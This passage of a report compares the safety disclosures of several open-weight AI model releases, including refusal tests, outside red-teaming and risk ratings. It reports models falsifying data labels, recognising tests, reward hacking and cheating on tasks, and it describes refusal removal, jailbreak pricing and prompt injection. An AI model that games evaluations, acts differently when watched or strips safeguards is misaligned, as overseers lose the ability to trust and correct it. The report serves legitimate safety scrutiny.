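The missing multimodal results are a particular loss because no other published test of Inkling measures the same thing. If the company ran every language in every format, it has results for 51 combinations, and a developer building a voice assistant in Hindi or Arabic would want to see the relevant one. An average wouldn't be enough. *ROK-FORTRESS*, Scale AI's adaptation of FORTRESS for Korea, reports that changing the language altered models' safety behaviour, and that the way language interacted with the prompts' Korean setting varied between models.

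The test most relevant to open weights used refusal-suppressed variants of Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard once people can retrain a model, so it trained these variants to comply with harmful requests and tested them on the CBRN and cyber evaluations. The variants gave no "new uplift" and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

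Retraining is a better way to estimate hidden ability than jailbreaking alone. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks also tend to make a model's answers worse, so testers who rely on them may underestimate what it can do. But Thinking Machines doesn't name the open models it used for comparison or state whether it removed their refusals too. Readers need to know this because models that still refused may have scored lower simply by declining some of the questions. That would make a model without refusals look relatively stronger, so it wouldn't undermine the company's conclusion.

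A more serious doubt is whether the experiment tested Inkling's "worst-case capabilities", as the company says it did. Thinking Machines describes only training the copies to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained copies of gpt-oss to get better at dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines may have done something similar without mentioning it. If it didn't, it measured only what Inkling can do when it stops refusing, which may be less than an attacker could train it to do.

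The pattern of disclosure is therefore the reverse of what would be most useful. All the safety scores on the card measure how Inkling behaves with its refusals intact, but Thinking Machines says people can remove them. The company gives no scores for its tests of what Inkling could do without refusals, and describes those tests only in words.

### What the outside testers examined

Four organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of Thinking Machines' model spec, an internal description of how the model should behave. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to elicit dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity capabilities. Apollo Research tested for sabotage, scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing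 to cooperate) and evaluation awareness (recognising when it is being tested).

This is a strong list of testers for a company's first model, and the division of work makes sense. But Thinking Machines summarizes all four testers' findings in one sentence: they did not identify capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models "or, where relevant", did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. These are different findings, and the company doesn't say which testers reached which. The finding about safeguards is presumably the relevant one for Handshake AI, but Inkling could respond to a suicidal teenager no worse than other open models do and still respond badly.

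The post also leaves out how long the testers had, whether they could use the refusal-suppressed variants, and whether each also tested Inkling-Small. Scale AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research do not appear to have published their own reports on Inkling, and Thinking Machines does not quote any of the four testers.

Apollo Research's public list shows what such information can add. It covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta up to October 2026, but not Inkling. The entry for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra says Apollo had three days with a near-final version. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41% to 51% of samples it remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

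Readers can't tell from the Inkling post whether Apollo had similar reservations. Apollo tested for evaluation awareness, so it presumably has a figure for how often Inkling recognised the tests. If Inkling often did, a finding that it rarely schemed in them would be much weaker evidence that it rarely schemes outside them.

FAR.AI also publishes detailed results from its own work. On 29 July 2026, the day before Inkling-Small came out, it launched a ranking of safeguards with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably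 cost more than $14,000. The four models it tested did not include Inkling.

Such a figure would be useful to businesses that offer Inkling to the public. It would matter less for misuse of the downloaded weights, since someone who has retrained the model to comply doesn't need a jailbreak. For that risk, it is more useful to know how capable FAR.AI found the model to be in biology and hacking, and what it compared Inkling with.

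### Inkling-Small

Thinking Machines held back the weights of Inkling-Small for testing, then released them on 30 July with the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). This shows that the company was willing to delay a release for testing, at least for a couple of weeks. The new card doesn't show whether the tests found anything or led to any changes, because its safety section matches the old card's word for word, apart from the model's name.

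Inkling-Small scored 71.6% on the adversarial FORTRESS prompts, compared with 78.0% for Inkling. On the benchmark's original scale, its risk score is 28.4 rather than 22.0, which is nearly 30% higher. It did slightly better than Inkling on the benign prompts, at 96.9%, and about the same on StrongREJECT, at 98.4%. Both cards describe the same "occasional tendency" to comply with disguised requests, so readers have to compare the tables to see that the smaller model is worse at refusing them.

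Inkling-Small is also easier to run. Thinking Machines Lab says the compressed version fits on a single Nvidia B300 processor, whereas the compressed Inkling needs four. Despite its size, Inkling-Small is more capable in some respects. It scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against Inkling's 77.6%, and 89.5% against 87.2% on a set of difficult science questions. But it has less factual knowledge, scoring 20.6% on a test of short factual questions against Inkling's 43.9%.

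These differences could affect the models' dangerous capabilities. In its post, Thinking Machines Lab suggests that much of the biological knowledge that makes a model dangerous comes from particular documents in its training data and can't simply be worked out by reasoning. If so, Inkling-Small might be less useful than Inkling to someone making a biological weapon but no less useful to a hacker. Separate CBRN and cyber scores for each model would have shown whether this is right, but the company gives one conclusion for both.

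### Opening a model in stages

The post also has a proposal for future models. Thinking Machines Lab argues that whether a release is safe depends on the world it enters as well as on the model. If people who defend computer systems get a new model before attackers do, they can use it to find and fix weaknesses. The company therefore suggests widening access in steps, each time choosing "the most open option the evidence supports":

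- A limited group gets access through an API, as when Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to prepare their defences.
- Vetted defenders can retrain the model on the company's servers, for example to build tools that detect attacks.
- Vetted researchers can examine the model's inner workings under controlled conditions.
- The public gets monitored access, so that the company can see how people try to misuse the model.
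- The company publishes the weights, if what it has learned supports doing so.

The order can vary, and a model may never reach the last step. The proposal's strength is that a company can reverse any step except the last. Hosted retraining is a middle stage that lets customers adapt the model while the company keeps control of it. Thinking Machines already sells this through Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favor it, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

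Thinking Machines did not follow these steps with Inkling; it released the weights to everyone on launch day. It argues that the model was not near the frontier and that models at least as strong in dangerous areas were already available to download. Its plan for Inkling 2 Small in November, which starts with closed access, is closer to the proposal.

The proposal has no rule for moving from one stage to the next. The company acknowledges this and lists the open questions, including what evidence should justify wider access and what should make it pause. It promised a more detailed framework covering evaluations, access criteria and "stop conditions", but none appears to have been published by early December 2026. Until one is, outsiders can't check whether a future release meets the company's standard, because the company hasn't said what result would fail.

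The company did follow through on a smaller promise. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, from August, offers researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for work on the safety of open-weight models. One suggested topic is how to estimate the worst an attacker could do with a model, and how much that adds to what is already possible. The company describes the relationship between an attacker's resources and the resulting risk as "poorly understood". This is candid and probably correct, but it is also a reason to want the details of the Inkling tests, since the company had relied on such estimates when it released the weights a few weeks earlier.

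### Inkling on the ten-item checklist

The marks below take both the card and the later post into account. Inkling-Small gets the same mark on every item.

| Item | Mark | What the company published |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN and cyber results | Stated in words | Comparable to existing open-weight models |
| 2. Loss-of-control results | Stated in words | "Materially below frontier capabilities" |
| 3. Refusal and jailbreak results | Numbers given | FORTRESS and StrongREJECT scores |
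| 4. Tests with safeguards removed | Stated in words | Refusal-suppressed variants gave no new uplift |
| 5. Named outside testers | Stated in words | Four names, their areas and a joint conclusion |
| 6. Thresholds or a safety framework | Stated in words | No material added risk; detailed framework promised |
| 7. Reasons for the release decision | Stated in words | Comparable or stronger models already available |
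| 8. Filtering of training data | Stated in words | Filtering "may" serve safety |
| 9. Known limits and advice to users | Stated in words | Weakness to role-play; advice to add filters |
| 10. Plans for reports and corrections after release | Stated in words | Framework promised; no full test report |

The mark for training data is generous. According to the card, the company's data processing may include filtering "to advance safety or other objectives", which doesn't establish that it removed anything dangerous from Inkling's data. In the post, Thinking Machines Lab cites early evidence that removing CBRN documents before training makes a model less dangerous while leaving its other abilities intact, but it calls the matter an open research question and doesn't mention trying this on Inkling.

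No item is absent, which is unusual for a young company and reflects a wide range of testing. If Thinking Machines did everything it describes, it probably has figures for at least the first five items. Publishing the scores of the refusal-suppressed variants, with the names and scores of the open models it compared them with, would most help outsiders judge its central claim. OpenAI had already published such figures for gpt-oss, so there is little reason to think they would be too dangerous to release.

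## What did Reflection AI promise about safety, and what did it publish with Beam?

Reflection AI made public commitments on safety a year before it released a model. In October 2025 it announced a $2 billion funding round and argued that openness makes AI safer, because outside researchers can help test models and reduce their risks. The trade publication eeNews Europe quotes the company as favouring "rigorous science conducted in the open" over secrecy. Reflection also acknowledged that open access to powerful models brings problems, and said it was investing in evaluation frameworks, security research and standards for responsible deployment.

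As eeNews Europe reports them, these commitments are so general that almost any testing would satisfy them. Reflection's argument about openness sets a stricter standard, because the company wanted outsiders to examine its methods as well as its models. They can do that only if Reflection publishes how it tested a model and what it found. If it released weights without that information, it would not meet its own standard, however good the tests were.

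### Hiring people to check releases

Reflection AI's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), posted in January, was for a safety lead. This person would run the red-teaming, check that every release "meets the lab's risk thresholds before it ships" and act as a "critical gatekeeper" for open weights. That is firmer than anything in the funding announcement, since a gatekeeper must be able to stop a release.

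But the advertisement shows only that Reflection wanted this work done, not that it filled the job or that the thresholds existed in January. A month earlier, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had listed twelve companies with published safety policies, and Reflection was not among them. Lacking a published policy is a minor failing in a company without a model, but it meant outsiders could not know what the gatekeeper was supposed to check.

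Another advertisement, online by August 2026, suggests that the process was still unfinished a couple of months before Beam came out. In *Research Program Manager*, Reflection AI sought someone to "stand up model safety operations as a function" and set up the procedures that connect safety tests to release decisions. This is weak evidence about timing, because companies often leave out-of-date advertisements online. Reflection AI also wanted the checks to be "rigorous without being a bottleneck". That may only mean avoiding needless delay, but checks that can never delay a release do little to control it.

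### From announcement to weights

| Date | What Reflection released |
|---|---|
| 5 October 2026 | An announcement with capability scores and token counts; early access to Beam |
| 16 October 2026 | Weights in several versions; training recipes; tools for measuring how retraining changes the guardrails; a small "drafter" model that speeds Beam up; settings for common serving software; a free public beta of the hosted service |
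| November 2026 | A technical report with a chapter on safety |
| Promised for later | The company's own safety tests, further safety research and tools |

The announcement was mainly about capability and cost. *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Beam did worse than the leading open models at coding but, by Reflection's account, needed three to four times less computation to run. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief executive as arguing that people can own intelligence only if it is open. Ownership is a good selling point, but it is a separate argument from safety, and a customer who fully owns a model also decides whether it keeps its guardrails.

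Eleven days passed between the announcement and the release of the weights, which is long enough for some useful testing. In that time, early users can find common jailbreaks and bugs, and the company can still retrain the model or postpone the release if the problems are serious. Outside testers can get results in less time, as Apollo Research did in three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Rare failures are much harder to find in eleven days. If a model fails dangerously in one conversation in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance that the failure occurs at least once, and then someone has to notice it. Eleven days is also too short for most studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous laboratory work, because researchers have to recruit volunteers and compare those who have the model with those who don't. Users with early access through a hosted service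 also can't test what happens when someone retrains the model, because they don't have the weights.

Reflection had also said on 5 October that the weights would arrive later that month. It could still have changed its mind, but the early-access period looks more like a wait before a planned release than a trial whose result would decide whether to release. Thinking Machines gave testing as its reason for holding back Inkling-Small's weights. The decision to release Beam's weights rested largely with Reflection. According to FutureSearch's timeline, the White House had finalised an exemption in August that spared open-weight models from a security review.

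It is less clear when readers could first see the safety results. The technical report dates from November, weeks after the weights were released. But a later version of Reflection AI's job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*, refers to two published documents, an "Open Safety Framework" and a "Beam Safety Technical Report". Searches in early December 2026 found neither as a separate document. The second may be an earlier version of the technical report's safety chapter, which Reflection describes as a report on Beam's safety training and evaluations. If Reflection published it on 16 October, the results were available when people downloaded the model. Otherwise, Reflection released the weights before the full evidence, as Meta had done with Muse Spark Open a day earlier.

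### What the technical report adds

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has about forty pages on safety, compared with fewer than 300 words in Inkling's model card. The report has sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, child safety, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read.

The report also confirms that Reflection trained Beam's base model itself, which press coverage had left uncertain. The first stage used 23.8 trillion tokens and took less than four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia processors. By the usual rule, this required about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the estimate for Inkling. That figure excludes the four weeks of reinforcement learning that followed, in which the model practised tasks and earned rewards for succeeding. This second stage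 ran on about 10,500 processors and took more than twice as much processor time as the first.

Reflection controlled the training data, so it could remove dangerous material before the model learned it. It says it filtered out harmful content and some kinds of personal data. Such filtering works best against dangers that depend on specialist knowledge. It does little to limit Beam's skill with tools and command lines, much of which came later, from practice during reinforcement learning.

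Reflection used a separate branch of training to teach Beam to refuse. It trained two "teacher" models from the same base model, one for coding and other practical tasks and the other to follow the company's safety policies. The safety teacher was first trained on examples of reasoning from the written policies, then with reinforcement learning that discouraged both harmful help and unnecessary refusals. Reflection combined the two teachers by distillation, in which the final model generates its own answers and is trained to match what the teachers would have written.

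When Reflection increased the size of its safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, the teacher wrongly refused 48.7% fewer harmless requests. This figure is relative, so the refusal rate could have fallen from 36% to about 18% or from 4% to about 2%, and only the first would make much difference to users. The figure also describes the teacher rather than the merged model, and some of the teacher's behaviour may be lost in the merging.

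The report describes one safety measure in its section on computing infrastructure, far from the safety chapter. Reflection trained Beam in isolated environments, but Beam needed some internet access to install software. Reflection filtered each environment's connections, sent many requests to its own copies of software libraries, and logged the traffic that passed through the filter. It says it did this because an agent with unrestricted access could harm other people's systems and could find ways to cheat on its tasks. Some traffic still reached outside services. This is useful safety information that a short model card would probably leave out, because developers rarely need to explain such precautions to customers.

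### How often Beam refuses

The main safety figures come from Iris Safety Evaluations (ISE), a set of tests that Reflection developed itself. In conversations, Beam refused or "pivoted" (presumably, steered towards a safer answer) on 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are not comparable with Inkling's FORTRESS scores, because the prompts and scoring differ.

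Both figures are averages over the turns of a conversation and over categories of harm, so they can hide failures. Suppose a user asks for the same dangerous instructions nine times, and the model refuses eight times before providing them. If every turn counts equally, the model scores 88.9% on that conversation, even though the user got the instructions. Averaging over categories can also hide failures. Reflection AI says ISE covers more than 15 kinds of harm. With exactly 15 categories of equal weight, a model could refuse 95% of harmful requests in 14 of them and none in the other, and still average nearly 89%.

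Reflection also describes Beam as being on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other model in its comparison did better on one of the two measures without doing worse on the other. This is a fairly weak claim, since a model that refused almost everything could also be on the frontier. Reflection adds that Beam refused or pivoted more often than any other open-weight model on the frontier. If Reflection compared only open-weight models, the two claims are nearly the same, because the model with the highest refusal rate is on the frontier unless another model ties with it. The 81.5% is more informative because it shows what users lose from this caution.

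These results also apply only to the version that Reflection tested. The company released several compressed copies of Beam, and compression can change a model's behaviour as well as its general ability. Reflection evidently knows this, because the later job advertisement includes checking that safety holds across compressed versions and with customers' own system prompts. The tools it released with the weights let customers run a similar check after retraining Beam, which helps businesses that want to keep the guardrails but doesn't stop anyone from removing them.

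If Reflection releases ISE as promised, outsiders could run the same tests on Beam and other models. Reflection wrote the policies, trained Beam to follow them and then designed the tests, so Beam may do better on ISE than on tests by people with different ideas of what is harmful. Outsiders could measure any gap by running both kinds of tests.

### What a "Limited" risk rating means

Under its safety framework, Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for all four severe risks it assessed: biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks. Reflection defines "Limited" to mean that, compared with similar open-weight models, Beam does not materially change the balance between attackers and defenders or materially widen the range of threats.

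OpenAI's "High" level concerns what a model can do, but under Reflection's definition a very dangerous model could be "Limited" if equally dangerous ones were already available to download. This is partly reasonable, because withholding one of several similar models may prevent little harm. However, small increases accumulate. If each new open model is 5% more useful to attackers than the last, no single release looks material, but after ten releases the total increase is 63%.

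The argument that Beam added little risk also depends on which models it is compared with. Meta released the more capable Muse Spark Open on 15 October, the day before Beam's weights came out, which made that argument easier to make. Beam also trails the leading open models on coding tests, which supports a low rating for cyberattack risk, since hacking and programming need many of the same skills.

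Reflection advertises a low cost per task, Marshall reports. That is a reason for more caution, because a low cost would help an attacker as much as any customer. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 40% of the time. A model that costs a third as much allows thirty attempts for the same money, which raises the chance to 79%. A fair comparison of cyber risk would therefore give each model the same budget rather than the same number of attempts.

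### Outside tests of Beam

The *Beam Model Technical Report* names two outside organisations that tested the model before deployment. Gray Swan, an AI security company, contributed four tests. One used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, to look for ways around Beam's safeguards. Two covered prompt injection, and one of these was a public contest that offered bounties. The fourth measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it.

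Irregular, another security company, independently evaluated Beam's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Reflection's account is no more than a page long, so it is probably a summary rather than a full description of the method. Outsiders also red-teamed Beam, as did Reflection's own staff and automated systems.

These tests suit a model built for agent work, because an agent that reads websites and files will encounter hidden instructions even when its user means no harm. Businesses can also act on the results. The outside tests of Inkling were different, and included tests for dangerous biological and chemical capabilities by FAR.AI and for scheming by Apollo Research. The Beam report's headings don't list an outside organisation for biology or chemistry, though the general red-teaming may have covered them.

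Reflection also has a partnership with Andon Labs, which has let Beam run a real business. A trial like this can reveal problems that short tests miss, such as an agent gradually abandoning its instructions or dealing dishonestly with a supplier. However, the job advertisement that mentions the trial does not give its length or results, and it is hard to generalise from one model's behaviour in one business.

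### Beam on the ten-item checklist

The marks in this table come from the technical report's overview and headings and from what Reflection released in October. "At least" means the report's detailed results could raise the mark.

| Item | Mark | What Reflection published |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN and cyber results | At least stated in words | "Limited" for biological, chemical and cyber risks |
| 2. Loss-of-control results | At least stated in words | "Limited"; an outside test of reward hacking |
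| 3. Refusal and jailbreak results | Numbers given | 88.9% of harmful requests refused or redirected; 81.5% of harmless ones answered |
| 4. Tests with safeguards removed | No mark | The overview doesn't settle whether Reflection ran any |
| 5. Named outside testers | At least stated in words | Gray Swan and Irregular, with their subjects |
| 6. Thresholds or a safety framework | At least stated in words | Open Safety Framework; a definition of "Limited" |
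| 7. Reasons for the release decision | At least stated in words | No material added risk beyond comparable open models |
| 8. Filtering of training data | At least stated in words | Harmful content and some personal data filtered out |
| 9. Known limits and advice to users | At least stated in words | Tools for checking guardrails after retraining |
| 10. Plans for reports and corrections after release | At least stated in words | ISE, further research and tools promised |

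Item 4 matters most for interpreting the "Limited" ratings. If Reflection tested only the released version, the model might have scored low on some biology or hacking tests because it refused to answer, rather than because it lacked the ability, and users could remove those refusals.

The advertisement that Reflection AI rewrote after Beam does list resistance to retraining attacks and to "abliteration" (the common name for subtracting the refusal direction) among the most important research problems for open weights.

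In the advertisement, Reflection also asks staff to evaluate radiological and nuclear risks and harmful manipulation, none of which is among the four risks it rated for Beam. It asks for trials, some in working laboratories, that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. It also wants filters that other companies can run when they host its models. Those filters would have to be cheap, because each hosting company decides whether to pay for them.

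## What do Arcee and Deep Cogito say about safety in their model cards and reports?

Arcee lists 41 capability scores and no safety scores across the four model cards for its largest model, Trinity Large. Its only direct statement about safety is on the cards for the two unfinished versions, where Arcee warns that these versions are not aligned for safety. Deep Cogito builds on other companies' base models, so the original developers' safety test results may no longer apply.

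Arcee had few people and little money when it trained Trinity Large. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that the company had 30 staff and had spent about $20 million on the model, roughly 40% of the money it had raised. In September, investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026).

### Four versions of Trinity Large

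Arcee published Trinity Large as a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training.

| Checkpoint | Training so far | Safety content of the card | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueBase | 10 trillion tokens of text, no instruction data | A warning | 16 |
| Base | 17 trillion tokens of text, no instruction tuning | The same warning | 12 |
| Preview | Base, plus instruction tuning on 20 billion tokens | None | 4 |
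| Thinking | Base, plus training in reasoning and agent tasks | None | 9 |

Arcee AI's model card for *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* describes the model as "not aligned for safety, helpfulness, or conversational tone". It adds that the model may show "raw or unstable behaviors" and that retraining it takes a lot of computing power and expertise. These warnings are accurate and suit a model meant for research, but they would fit almost any base model.

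Arcee seems to have reused its list of limitations without checking it. The list also appears in CollectionStudio's *Trinity-Large-Base*, a copy of Arcee's Base card on another Hugging Face account. One listed limitation is that the model has had no training on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, but the card also describes such training and gives a limit of 512,000 tokens. The safety warning is still true of Base, but the mistake suggests that Arcee didn't write the list from tests of that checkpoint.

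The card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* omits the warning and has no section on limitations, although Arcee describes the model as "chat-ready" and offers it on its own chat site. The omission could suggest that instruction tuning solved the safety problem, though Arcee doesn't claim this. Arcee also doesn't mention whether its chat site filters harmful requests.

The card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking* is much longer, but most of it is code and setup instructions. It warns developers in some detail that the model may produce malformed tool commands if they delete its earlier reasoning from a long conversation. This advice about reliability is useful, and similar advice about security would have been just as useful. Arcee recommends the model for agents that sort email, but the card has no results for prompt injection, which two of the outside tests of Beam covered.

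The Thinking model also writes out its reasoning before it answers. Arcee doesn't advise developers to filter that reasoning, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

These omissions are unusual even by the loose standards of Hugging Face. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found safety-specific fields in the documentation of 376 (75%). The search used keywords, so even a vague disclaimer could count. How thorough a model's documentation was had almost no relation to its popularity and depended much more on who developed it.

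### What the technical report covers

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's design, data, hardware and training. It reports tests of the model's capabilities and speed, but no tests of refusals, dangerous capabilities or behaviour as an agent.

The report openly describes engineering failures. In the first attempts at training, the model began to send too much of its work to a few of its 256 experts, and progress stalled. The team was short of time and made six changes at once, so it could not tell which ones had worked. A bug had also switched off a term meant to keep training stable. Since the team was willing to publish all this, it probably ran few safety tests or did not think they belonged in the report, rather than hiding bad results.

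The report's account of training data matters most for safety, because Arcee controlled what its base model learned. The data company DatologyAI prepared all the text for the first stage of training, including more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion of those came from rewriting web pages. DatologyAI selected high-quality documents and had a model rephrase them, for example as questions and answers, partly to pack in more information and make it easier to learn from.

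Sirovatka and colleagues don't mention removing dangerous material. Selecting for quality is no substitute, since a clear and accurate account of how to grow a pathogen would presumably score well. If such documents were selected, rewriting them could have given the model several versions to learn from. DatologyAI may have filtered them out, but a reader can't tell.

The later training was brief because Arcee had spent most of its time on the computing cluster on the first stage, so it calls Preview a preliminary release. The team filtered the instruction examples for "quality, formatting, and length", then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning. Software scored the responses to some prompts, for example by checking their format, and a learned reward model scored the rest. The report doesn't mention teaching the model to refuse.

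Preview may have learned some refusals anyway. Part of its instruction data came from "stronger teacher models", which the report does not name, and a model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's habits. Chae and colleagues use the term "hidden heritage problem" to describe users' inability to tell whether a model's refusals come from its developer or from another model earlier in its lineage. Naming the teachers would have been consistent with Arcee's argument in the report that businesses need clear information about where data comes from and should not have to rely on "opaque third-party checkpoints".

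### Why release a model that hasn't learned to refuse?

A base model continues whatever text it receives. If a user types a question, the model may answer it, or it may write five more questions as if completing an exam paper. It may also imitate refusals in its training data.

Researchers want base models because later training hides what a model learned in the first stage. Someone studying how refusals form, for instance, needs a version from before they formed. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told the newsletter Interconnects that true base models began to disappear around the time of Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, as developers mixed more and more instruction data into the first stage. Arcee saved TrueBase after 10 trillion tokens, before adjusting the training for the final phases, so that researchers could study the effects of plain text alone.

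Some businesses want a base model too. VentureBeat suggests that companies in heavily regulated industries could use TrueBase for their own audits and "custom alignment". A hospital or a bank may need different refusal rules from a general assistant's, and it may be easier to train those rules into a base model than to remove another developer's first.

Releasing a base model probably adds little risk if the same company also releases the finished assistant. Skilled attackers can cheaply strip out the assistant's refusals, and unskilled ones will find the base model awkward to use. The greater risk comes from what both models know and can do. A safety document for a base model should therefore focus on its knowledge and capabilities, and a small company can produce several kinds of results about them.

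Multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge are the easiest safety tests to run. Arcee already ran ordinary multiple-choice tests on TrueBase, and the labels beside its scores match those of the LM Evaluation Harness, a free testing program. That program can also run WMDP, a public set of questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, so adding it would have taken very little extra work.

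Testers can also give a base model harmful requests and count how often it helps, as a recent experiment described below did. The developer can state what it removed from the training data. It can also briefly train a copy of the model to follow instructions, then run more practical tests of dangerous capability on that copy.

That last kind of test matters because a base model's scores can greatly understate how capable it could become with further training. Preview scored 24.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while Thinking, which Arcee trained from the same Base checkpoint, scored 96.3%. Dangerous skills that depend on long chains of reasoning could improve similarly, so a low score on a base model gives a minimum for later versions but little information about the maximum.

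### Who is responsible once a customer adapts the model?

Arcee's main argument to customers is that they can control the model completely. "We built Trinity so you can own it," the company told VentureBeat. It has been less clear about who should check that an altered model is still safe. Atkins, chief executive Mark McQuade and researcher Varun Singh did not discuss this in the first hour of their interview with Interconnects, though they talked at length about customising models, hosting them and choosing licences.

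Atkins explained that Arcee had moved away from setting up each customer's hosting because the work risked turning the company into a consultancy, without a "very clear separation of concern" between it and the client. He was talking about business, but the same problem applies to safety. If Arcee retrains a model to process a customer's invoices and the retraining weakens its refusals, the customer may assume that Arcee tested for this, while Arcee assumes that the customer will. The contract or model card could specify who does the testing.

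Atkins also argued that Arcee can customise Trinity better than it could customise someone else's model, because it knows what data was used late in Trinity's training. That knowledge would also help Arcee predict which refusals and dangerous skills a customer's changes might affect. This is an advantage over companies that build on other developers' models, but customers benefit only if Arcee shares the information.

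TrueBase and Preview have the Apache 2.0 licence, and the card for Thinking now lists OpenMDW 1.1, a newer licence that is also permissive. Neither licence bans harmful uses, so customers are left to decide which uses are acceptable. Chae and colleagues found acceptable-use policies, which contain such bans, for only 106 of the 500 models they examined. They argue that a developer can't easily combine such a policy with Apache 2.0, because the licence already grants broad and unconditional rights. The law may impose duties on a company that modifies a model, whatever the licence allows.

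### An outside test of Trinity

Searches in early December 2026 found only one outside safety test of Trinity Large, and it was small. In *Our First AdvBench Results*, the research programme Failure First describes sending Preview 30 undisguised requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 openly harmful prompts. Preview complied with 11 of them, or 36.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 55%. Nvidia's Nemotron Super complied with none of the 50 it received.

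These numbers are unreliable because a simple program judged the answers by looking for typical refusal phrases. It marked four of Nemotron's 50 answers as harmful, but a person read all 50 and found that every one was a refusal. The program had missed phrases with a missing space, such as "Icannot". Failure First describes no similar check of Trinity's answers and warns that its results need regrading before anyone cites them.

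Preview probably refused fewer open requests than Nemotron did, which would fit Arcee's account of hurried later training. Even if the program misjudged five of the eleven answers, Preview would have complied with 6 of 30 requests, with an interval of about 10% to 37%. Nemotron complied with none of 50, which gives an upper limit of about 7%.

The more relevant model now is Thinking, which Arcee trained much further than Preview. Its refusal rate could be higher or lower than Preview's. Arcee could have measured it in an afternoon by running the 520 prompts and having another model grade the replies.

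### Deep Cogito's borrowed base models

Deep Cogito trains other companies' base models to reason. It has used models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's is the largest.

| Release | Parameters | Built on |
|---|---|---|
| Cogito v1, April 2025 | 3, 8 and 70 billion | Meta's Llama |
| | 14 and 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen |
| Cogito v2, July 2025 | 70, 109 and 405 billion | Meta's Llama |
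| | 671 billion | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| Cogito v2.1, November 2025 | 671 billion | DeepSeek-V3-Base |

Deep Cogito calls its method iterated distillation and amplification. A model uses extra computation to reach better answers, then learns to produce answers of that quality more directly, and the cycle repeats. The name comes from researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for keeping powerful AI aligned with human wishes. Deep Cogito uses the idea mainly to improve capability, so the name is not evidence that its models are safe.

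Deep Cogito publishes little documentation. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, classes Cogito v2.1 as a release by blog post. It found no scientific paper, no information about the data used in Deep Cogito's own training, and no training code in the code repository. Searches in early December 2026 found no safety scores from Deep Cogito for any of its models and no outside safety tests of them.

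Users can also easily overlook where the model came from. Deep Cogito named the large v2 model "cogito-v2-preview-deepseek-671B-MoE", but its successor's name, "cogito-671b-v2.1", omits DeepSeek. In the sample code in Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1*, a user asks the model who created it, and the model answers "Deep Cogito". That answer is reasonable for the finished product, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whose data the model had learned from.

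### How further training changes refusals

A base model's safety results can become outdated quickly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured this on twelve versions of OLMo 3, a small model whose developer published the weights from each stage of training. All twelve have 7 billion parameters and come from the same base model. The researchers gave each version harmful requests from two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answers gave real help. The table shows the share of answers it judged unsafe.

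| Version of OLMo 3 | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Ordinary assistant, after training on examples | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Ordinary assistant, final version | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Reasoning model, after training on examples | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Reasoning model, final version | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Base plus reinforcement learning on mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| Base plus reinforcement learning on general tasks | 55.7% | Above 35.4% |

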